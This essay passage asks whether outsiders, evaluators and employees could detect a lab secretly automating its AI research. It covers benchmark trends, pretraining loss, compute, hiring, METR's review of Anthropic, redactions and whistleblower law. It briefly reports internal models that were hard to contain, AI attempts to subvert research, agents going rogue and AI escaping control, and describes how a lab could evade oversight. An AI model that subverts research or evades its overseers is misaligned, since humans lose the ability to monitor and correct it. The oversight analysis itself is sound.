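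Reports at fixed intervals would also lag behind the research. A rule could instead require a lab to give notice within a few days of first running a whole line of research without human direction, just as New York requires notice of a serious incident within 72 hours. This would be easier to enforce than a rule about full automation of the entire company, because the lab would have to report the first such line of research rather than wait until all its work was automated.

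Even a prompt and accurate report might never reach the public. Under most of the proposals, labs would give the sensitive details to officials in confidence, and few proposals set out when those officials should tell anyone else. A government that wanted the lab to stay ahead of foreign rivals could keep the details secret even if the lab had complied fully with the law.

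## Could outsiders detect undisclosed automation from public signs?

Suppose the lab that automated its research in March 2027 doesn't tell the public, and any officials it has informed keep quiet too. Outsiders could still watch how its models score on tests, how often it releases them, how much computing power it buys, whom it hires and what it charges. Automation would probably affect all of these, but so would many ordinary business decisions.

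### Benchmark scores

A lab whose research has sped up should produce better models sooner, so test scores are the obvious public sign to check. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

If automation doubled that pace, the best score would rise by 14 points in six months instead of 7. If scores typically scatter by about 3 points around the trend for other reasons, a release would stand out once it was 6 points above the old trend, or twice the usual scatter. That would take just over five months. Epoch AI's 90% prediction range implies a similar threshold, since its upper end for a model released in mid-November 2026 was about 6 points above the trend.

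A single high score could still be luck, since chance alone would put about one release in 40 that far above the trend. A careful analyst would wait for the next record, and new records have come about every two months.

Outsiders also can't test a model until it goes on sale, and OpenAI was running experiments with Astra weeks before it did. Anthropic still had not released an internal model from August in early December, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If this delay is three months, outsiders would have good evidence of a doubling after about ten months. The table repeats the calculation for other acceleration factors.

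| Acceleration factor | Until one release stands out | Until outsiders have good evidence | Progress by then, measured at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 7.6 months | 23 months |
| 10 | Under 3 weeks | 5.6 months | 56 months |

Outsiders would notice a tenfold acceleration in about half the time it takes to notice a doubling, but by then the lab would have made progress that would have taken more than four years at its old pace.

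A scatter of 3 points may be too cautious. All 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 came within about 2.2 points of Epoch AI's trend line. With a scatter of 1.5 points, outsiders would have good evidence of a doubling after about seven and a half months. But Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models, and each score is uncertain. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from about 159 to 166.

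The example also assumes that the automated lab already has the best model, which makes detection easier. A lab that started 10 points behind could improve twice as fast as the leaders for more than eight months without setting a record. Analysts could track each lab's scores separately, but they would wait longer for confirmation because each lab releases fewer models than the whole industry. And if a lab kept its best models in-house and sold weaker ones, its public scores could stay on trend indefinitely.

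Some tests are also becoming too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated a horizon of around 40 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the longest task in the test took people 30 hours. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

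The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A lab's progress could therefore appear to speed up or slow down even if the pace of its research had not changed.

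### Why a faster trend would not reveal its cause

Growth in the index has already sped up once for reasons that had little to do with automated research. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It has risen by 14 points a year since. Epoch AI notes that labs made several changes within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

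Analysts also took a long time to establish when this acceleration began. Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, but its analysis included a model released in November 2025, so it was completed at least 19 months after the acceleration started. Someone looking for it from the start might have found it sooner.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's recent acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one, large-scale reasoning training. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted this training later. The scores alone can't rule this out. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only narrow the acceleration factor to between about 1.3 and 3, according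 to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A jump by a single model is even harder to interpret. Mythos Preview seemed to show six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, but outside estimates for the public version put it roughly on trend. Todd thought the likeliest explanations were luck, a lab catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. Todd was more sceptical that AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers enough to explain the jump.

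### The pace of releases

Automation could let a lab release models more often, but a lab can also release more often by making each improvement smaller. Something like that has already happened across the industry. In Epoch AI's data, companies set six records in the year from 12 September 2024 and seven in the next nine months, yet the best score kept rising at about the same rate.

A lab could also hide faster progress by keeping to its usual release schedule. Each new model would then be a bigger improvement on the last, so outsiders would learn more from benchmark points gained per month than from the number of releases.

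### Computing power and electricity

Automated researchers would use a lot of computing power, but they might not noticeably raise a lab's total use, because chips are scarce and labs already try to keep theirs busy. A data centre may draw about as much electricity when it serves customers as when it runs research agents. Building permits and satellite images can show how much capacity a lab is adding, but not what the lab will use it for.

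Outsiders might learn a little more from hourly power readings. Customer demand rises and falls during the day, while agents can work around the clock, so a site that switched from serving customers to running research might use power more steadily. But a lab could produce the same pattern by filling quiet hours with training runs, and several companies may share one data centre, which would make its power use harder to attribute to any one of them.

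The split of a lab's computing power between serving customers and internal work would be more informative. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect automation to shift computing power towards running models inside the company. Outsiders can estimate a lab's total, subtract what its customers probably use and attribute the rest to internal work. But modest errors in the two estimates produce a large error in the remainder. If a lab has between 90 and 110 units and its customers use between 50 and 70, internal work could take anything from 20 to 60, so the lab could triple its internal use without going outside that range.

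Even an exact figure for internal work would not show which experiments were designed by people and which by agents. 机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people often overestimate how much computing power the company needs to train its models. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model.

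### Hiring and publications

A lab with automated research would eventually need fewer researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking headcount, which outsiders can estimate from job advertisements and online profiles. They also suggest tracking the gap between the strongest and weakest researchers, which useful AI tools could widen.

Hiring might rise before it fell, though. While people still have to supervise agents, a researcher who can direct fifty of them is more valuable. A lab hiding its automation also has good reason to keep paying researchers it no longer needs, because those who leave may talk or join a competitor. Outsiders would therefore probably see staff numbers fall late, if at all. Even then, the job cuts may have an ordinary explanation, such as a shortage of money or a move from research to products.

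A lab that automated its research might publish less to protect its methods, or more because agents make papers easier to write. Labs already keep so much secret that outsiders would probably not notice a gap in publications like the one Flyorov spotted in fission research.

Public research contests give clearer evidence, because outsiders can see who contributed what. METR's *Notes* describe a study that classified human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another study examined whether AI had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records can show that agents can do useful research, but not how much of its research a particular lab has automated.

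### Prices, usage limits and revenue

If a lab could do more valuable research with its chips, it might raise prices or tighten usage limits to free some of them for research. The market price of computing power might also rise, and Todd expects it to approach the value of the work AI can do with that power. A widely used AI chip, the H100, rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, while a typical American office worker earned about $50 an hour.

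Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose by 30% in four months. Todd noted that demand for coding agents might explain this. Rental prices also cover the whole market, so outsiders can't use them to tell which lab, if any, has automated its research.

Automation might even lower a lab's prices, if the AI systems doing its research found cheaper ways to run models. Usage limits are no easier to interpret, because a lab may tighten them when a product is unexpectedly popular or a data centre is late. A lab that had automated its research could also avoid tightening them by buying more chips.

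Todd favours revenue as a measure of progress because it is harder to manipulate. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and early in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of about eightfold. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total could grow faster as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company sped up. A lab that moved chips from serving customers to research might even report slower revenue growth.

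### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

One of the sharpest signs of acceleration in 2026 came from data that OpenAI chose to publish. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. As the model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each next piece, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

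overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At those losses, the models typically gave the correct next piece of text probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) then analysed the record, which covers 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. It fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it did in about five years at the old one. METR gives a range of four to ten for the ratio, depending on how the lines are fitted,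 according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Automation is only one possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After the fix, OpenAI could have applied its human researchers' accumulated work, and computing power it had not yet used for pretraining, in quick succession. gw thinks anyone who credits automation should first rule out this explanation.

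The account fits the slow years before 2026 well. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The sevenfold ratio is therefore large partly because the earlier rate was so low. But OpenAI's researchers began relying heavily on agents in the same months that the loss started falling faster, so the timing fits either explanation or both.

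Part of the change could also be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some of the progress before 2026. If the loss was falling by 0.044 a year before then, the later rate would be about 3.5 times as fast rather than seven times. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. OpenAI concedes that its test data is limited.

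Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against the computing power used to train them. That would help outsiders tell whether improvements came from larger training runs or better methods, but not whether people or AI found those methods.

The broader capability indexes don't show a matching break. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers tentatively explain this by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use long answers to reach a solution. A lab can improve that skill without improving its base models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

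This gap may be large in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the best scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs are similar, someone watching only the loss would miss about half of their progress.

Outsiders could not have discovered the faster fall in loss because they had neither OpenAI's private code nor most of its base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that the record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. The public still did not learn of the change until about nine months after it began.

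Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response on 4 December. Techkoll reports that this curve also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the two curves directly. A lab that wanted to hide its acceleration would not publish its curve.

### What the volume of code can show

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day has risen eightfold, and what this implies about research productivity is also debated. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa, one of its researchers, that under standard economic assumptions the rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. But METR (2026) has also cautioned that research productivity is hard to infer from code production.

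The answer depends on how much more research a lab gets from more code. Eight times as much code would double research output if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, but would increase it by only about 40% if output rises with the sixth root. Outsiders can't tell from the number of lines which is closer to the truth, particularly since agents may write longer programs than people do or rewrite code that already worked.

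Kwa's conclusion is also about individual productivity, and overall progress would speed up by less. Todd cites a lower estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's staff about 1.6 times as productive, rather than the four times they reported. Todd calculates that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. The Epoch Capabilities Index would then rise by an extra 2.8 points a year, and would take more than two years to get 6 points above its earlier trend. Outsiders might see signs of such a small acceleration in code volume long before they saw it in benchmarks, but only if the company told them how much code it had written.

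### Fourteen measures of automation

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of how far research has been automated, how fast AI is progressing and whether human oversight is keeping up. The table sorts the measures by whether outsiders can at least estimate them.

| Measure | How automation might affect it | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Models' scores on AI research tasks | They should rise beforehand | Outsiders, for released models |
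| AI alone compared with people alone and mixed teams | AI alone may pull ahead | Outsiders, at considerable cost |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | No clear effect; worse results mean more oversight is needed | Outsiders, for released models |
| Computing power needed to reach a given score | It may fall faster | Outsiders, roughly |
| Number and performance of researchers | Headcount may fall | Outsiders, for headcount |
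| Division of computing power between activities | More may go to internal use of models | Outsiders, roughly |
| Computing power's share of research spending | It may rise | The company |
| Staff reports of AI use and productivity | Both may rise | The company |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | It may grow | The company |
| How researchers spend their time | More may go to checking AI's work | The company |
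| Actions AI may take without approval | The list may lengthen | The company |
| Share of deliberately staged sabotage that oversight catches | It may fall if oversight lags | The company |
| Share of AI's work that has defects | It could rise or fall | The company |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | They may become more frequent | The company |

Outsiders can test what released models can do and estimate some of a lab's resources. They need the lab's records to find out who makes the decisions or whether anyone checks the results. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, their financial accounts may help outsiders estimate how much of the research budget goes to computing power.

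Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. These totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the first lab to automate. If AI led all the research at one lab and 20% of it at each of four others of the same size, the industry-wide figure would be only 36%.

### What would be persuasive, and when

The most persuasive public evidence of undisclosed automation would be a lab's models improving well beyond their previous trend on several kinds of test, in at least two successive releases, while competitors' models did not. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for a sustained rise, and a widely known new training method would be less likely if competitors had not sped up too. The lab might still have found a better method that its rivals lacked.

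Outsiders would then need reasonable estimates of the lab's staff and computing power. If neither had grown enough to explain the faster progress, automation would be the most likely cause. Published pretraining losses would strengthen the case, especially alongside the computing power used for each model. This evidence wouldn't show whether people still directed or approved the work, so outsiders might correctly conclude that AI was doing most of the research without knowing whether the lab had fully automated it.

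In the example, the lab automated its research in March 2027. It would first have to use its faster research to train a new model, and gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. If progress then doubled, outsiders would have good evidence of an acceleration after the ten months calculated earlier, in about spring 2028. By then the lab would have made roughly two years of progress at the old pace. If it sold only its existing models, outsiders would have no new scores to compare, and their estimates of its staff and computing power would probably be too rough to reveal the automation.

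## What can evaluators and employees reveal from inside?

In the example, people inside the lab would know in March 2027 what outsiders might not work out until spring 2028. An outside evaluator could publish figures that readers have some reason to trust, but can work inside the lab only with the company's permission. An employee can speak without that permission, but risks being fired or sued and may have trouble proving anything.

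### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example of what an evaluator can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic showed them measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

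Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

The evaluators worked from records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. The access still exceeded METR's expectations. But such an assessment depends on the company keeping honest records, and METR said the practices used in an earlier review of Anthropic, in 2025, would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

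### What the estimate rests on

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This headline estimate was a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and most but not all of the team shared it. Readers can examine only the evidence based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the main figures that Bot Mutiny reports.

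| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

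The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Alternative assumptions gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make a comparison that includes the competitors a poorer guide to Anthropic's own progress. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison.

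Mowshowitz reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku model, to 1.9. The increase is well within the margin of error, but the unreleased models also made a lasting change in pace more plausible. From the released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old pace. The difference matters for forecasts because, unlike a single jump, a steeper trend keeps adding to the lead.

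METR placed a model that Anthropic never released on the timeline by using the date when most employees could use it. Outsiders can't observe that date, and it may be more informative about a lab's research than a launch date, because the model can start helping to build its successor as soon as employees can use it.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the causes simply add up, AI's share of a doubling would be 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the causes. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had removed the day or two it used to take to implement each one, while another said hiring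 was probably the biggest factor.

METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had already published an estimate of the speed-up, 1.5 or more, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September.

Another of METR's findings is more useful than the acceleration factor for finding out whether a lab has automated its research. Chan and Huamani quote METR's statement that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". This describes who does the work, which no benchmark can show. METR published it a week after finishing at the company. An evaluator with the same access in March 2027 could report within weeks that the statement was no longer true, if the lab approved that sentence for publication.

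### The redaction right

Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore learn that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, but not how it reached that view. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

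Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. This defence is reasonable, because competitors could learn from the details which techniques work.

Redactions seem to matter less when the subject is safety, because a company can explain how it guards its agents without revealing how it trains them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would go rogue. It states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

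Still, outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a technique or spares the company embarrassment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement at all. She argues that the study of how AI might escape human control is too young to have settled methods, so auditors have few standards to apply, and that other researchers need the evidence itself to develop them. METR's guess of 80% illustrates the problem, because another careful team might have guessed 50% from the same data.

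To test this without publishing anything sensitive, a company could let a second team read the same evidence and publish its own estimate. Anthropic already works with other evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and reports early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

Legislators have also asked to see the missing evidence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the full report or the omitted information. Pip White, who signed the reply, conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

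Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted that commercial secrets might be a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic would find this hard to rebut on its stated grounds, because METR's staff had already seen the same evidence in confidence. However, British parliamentary committees have little power to punish a refusal. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress, which has stronger powers, to subpoena the company, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

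### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models, each with a section on automating research. METR has reviewed two of these sections, and its reviews show what an evaluator can add when a company has already disclosed something.

Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) accepted this conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

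That report also relied heavily on unpublished material, such as internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the evaluators did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

In August the gap between public and private knowledge was easier to see, because Anthropic wrote two versions. In the public one, which came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

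Brinsa adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The evaluators thought "roughly 2" was more informative than "less than 2". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about whether the true figure was above or below it. This mattered because Anthropic's safety threshold also used the figure 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

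The public learned this on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report came out, and might never have learned it without an evaluator who had read both versions.

Anthropic deserves some credit for that. It gave METR the private version and could apparently have redacted METR's account of it, since the wording was not public. It also let METR publish an estimate that bore on a share sale planned for the same month. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judges the August document fairly warmly because Anthropic volunteered a lot of alarming information. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the document revealed an internal model, called Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. A lab set on secrecy would have done none of this, so METR's work at Anthropic is weak evidence of what evaluators could extract from a less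 willing company.

### How far an invited evaluator can go

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR, while a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

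Gyges made this criticism in September, before the assessment appeared, and the assessment supports only part of it. METR contradicted Anthropic's public wording on a sensitive point, which an evaluator controlled by the company would have avoided. On the other hand, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic while the two organisations were in close contact, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

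The complaint that evaluators lack authority has held up better. When Anthropic dropped the planned check on how much of its computing power went to safety, METR had no power to make it go ahead. METR's access also provides no evidence about the pace at the other labs. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026, but they were testing how well OpenAI monitored its agents.

If the lab in the example had an embedded evaluator and wanted to hide full automation, it could refuse requests for data on the teams concerned, redact the finding, or end the arrangement. Outsiders could detect each of these if the evaluator had published on a regular schedule and was free to report redactions. Readers would notice that an expected assessment had not appeared, much as Flyorov noticed the missing physics papers. They could not be sure why, since the two sides might have disagreed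 over money or staffing. But a lab that has never admitted an outside evaluator can stay silent without anyone noticing a change, so an agreement signed before there is anything to hide is more useful than one negotiated afterwards.

### What the law protects employees for saying

An employee can disclose information even when the company refuses consent. The law offers limited protection for doing so, because most of it covers reports of lawbreaking, and automating research is legal.

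California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, but the law does not list the press. A pretraining researcher who noticed that people no longer chose the experiments would probably not be protected, and might have no danger or violation to report.

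California protects employees who report any suspected breach of the law to the government. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report one. Neither protection helps much if the lab has broken no law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and to report those concerns to their directors at least every quarter. If a lab had automated AI research, its directors might already know.

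Securities law could help more. Securities and Exchange Commission rules forbid companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to the agency. When a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. If the lab had told investors in April that AI led 40% of its research when AI was doing all of it, an employee could report this with strong protection and a chance of a large reward. But there might be no violation to report if the lab had told investors nothing.

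Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a June 2024 open letter, writing that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, was meant to cover reports of serious dangers from AI as well as violations. A duty to report automation would also narrow the gap. If California required labs to state their automation levels, as its officials have recommended, a lab that reported AL4 when it had reached AL5 would be breaking the law, and any employee who told the state would be reporting a violation.

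Contracts can discourage people from speaking even where the law would protect them. In May 2024 Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused, Kokotajlo among them, could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI gave up the practice within days and released most former employees from their promises, but ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover technical and commercial secrets, stayed in force. An employee who wants to say publicly that AI now runs the research would have to guess whether a court would treat that fact as a trade secret. Employees who own shares in a company about to go public could also lose a lot of money by damaging it.

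### Leaks to journalists

Despite these risks, some people at AI companies talk to reporters. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

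OpenAI and Anthropic both responded without issuing a denial. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report made public something important that neither company had announced in those terms, and did so without their consent. But it is weak evidence about automation, because a reader can't tell how many employees "many" is, how much more powerful the models are, or how much research they do. METR's assessment gives figures and describes its method, but it leaves out anything Anthropic chose to remove. The two support each other on one point, since METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models that suggested faster progress.

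An earlier leak shows how little outsiders may learn from an accurate tip. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters could not verify what the system could do, and people argued for months about whether it was a breakthrough or a rumour. The leak came about ten months before OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model that grew out of this work, in September 2024, but almost nobody outside the company could use the information.

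A leak about full automation would also be hard to believe. AI companies and their admirers have made so many extravagant claims that a post announcing the start of an intelligence explosion would look like one more. To be believed, an employee would need documents, such as logs of agents running a research programme from start to finish, an internal paper on a result the agents had produced, or a long series of messages among managers. Copying these is much riskier than talking, and more likely to break the law. Employees who expect to face this choice would do well to decide beforehand what evidence would justify speaking and whom they would approach.

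### Fewer people who could tell

Kokotajlo expects secrecy to get easier as AI replaces staff, and reassigning those staff could make it easier still. Today, hundreds of researchers at a leading lab would notice if their work sped up dramatically. Once agents can do most of that work, the lab could move many of these researchers to other projects and leave a small group of senior scientists directing thousands of agents. Reassigning researchers would attract less attention than dismissing them.

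The agents would be easier to control than the people they replaced. They cannot go home or take a job at a competitor. The company can record everything they write, question them at any time and erase their memories. It can also use AI to watch its remaining employees' computers for signs of a leak. Strict separation between teams normally slows research because people can't find out what their colleagues know, but an AI assistant could give each employee the facts needed for a task without revealing the wider project.

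Secrecy could depend heavily on how many people know. If each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret in any month, 500 people have about a 5% chance of keeping it for six months, while 20 people have an 89% chance. Six months of secrecy is also worth more to a lab whose research is going several times faster.

The risk of a leak could be higher than this, because the twenty who remain would know far more than a typical employee does now and would be keeping a far more serious secret. If that made each of them ten times as likely to talk, their chance of keeping the secret for six months would fall to about 30%. But the lab would choose them partly for their loyalty, so the risk might be lower instead.

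The lab would also have to shrink the main project from 500 people to twenty without alerting the other 480. Automation has been gradual so far, and the staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have watched it happen. People moved off the project would know how well the agents were doing when they left and could guess what happened next. Companies are slow to reorganise, and one that depends on its researchers' goodwill may not want to treat them as suspects.

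A lab might also be unable to isolate itself so completely. It needs money, and it may need to learn from how customers use its newest models. These needs make total secrecy less likely over several years, but they are less pressing over a few months, when a lab could live on the money it had already raised and the revenue from older models. Overall, it seems less likely that a handful of people would keep the secret than that vague information would leak and outsiders would argue about it while the research continued.

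Automation would also weaken whistleblower protections, because SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks. Anthropic has told investors that its models increasingly do its safety research too. If a lab handed most of that work to agents, the law would protect few people who spoke up.

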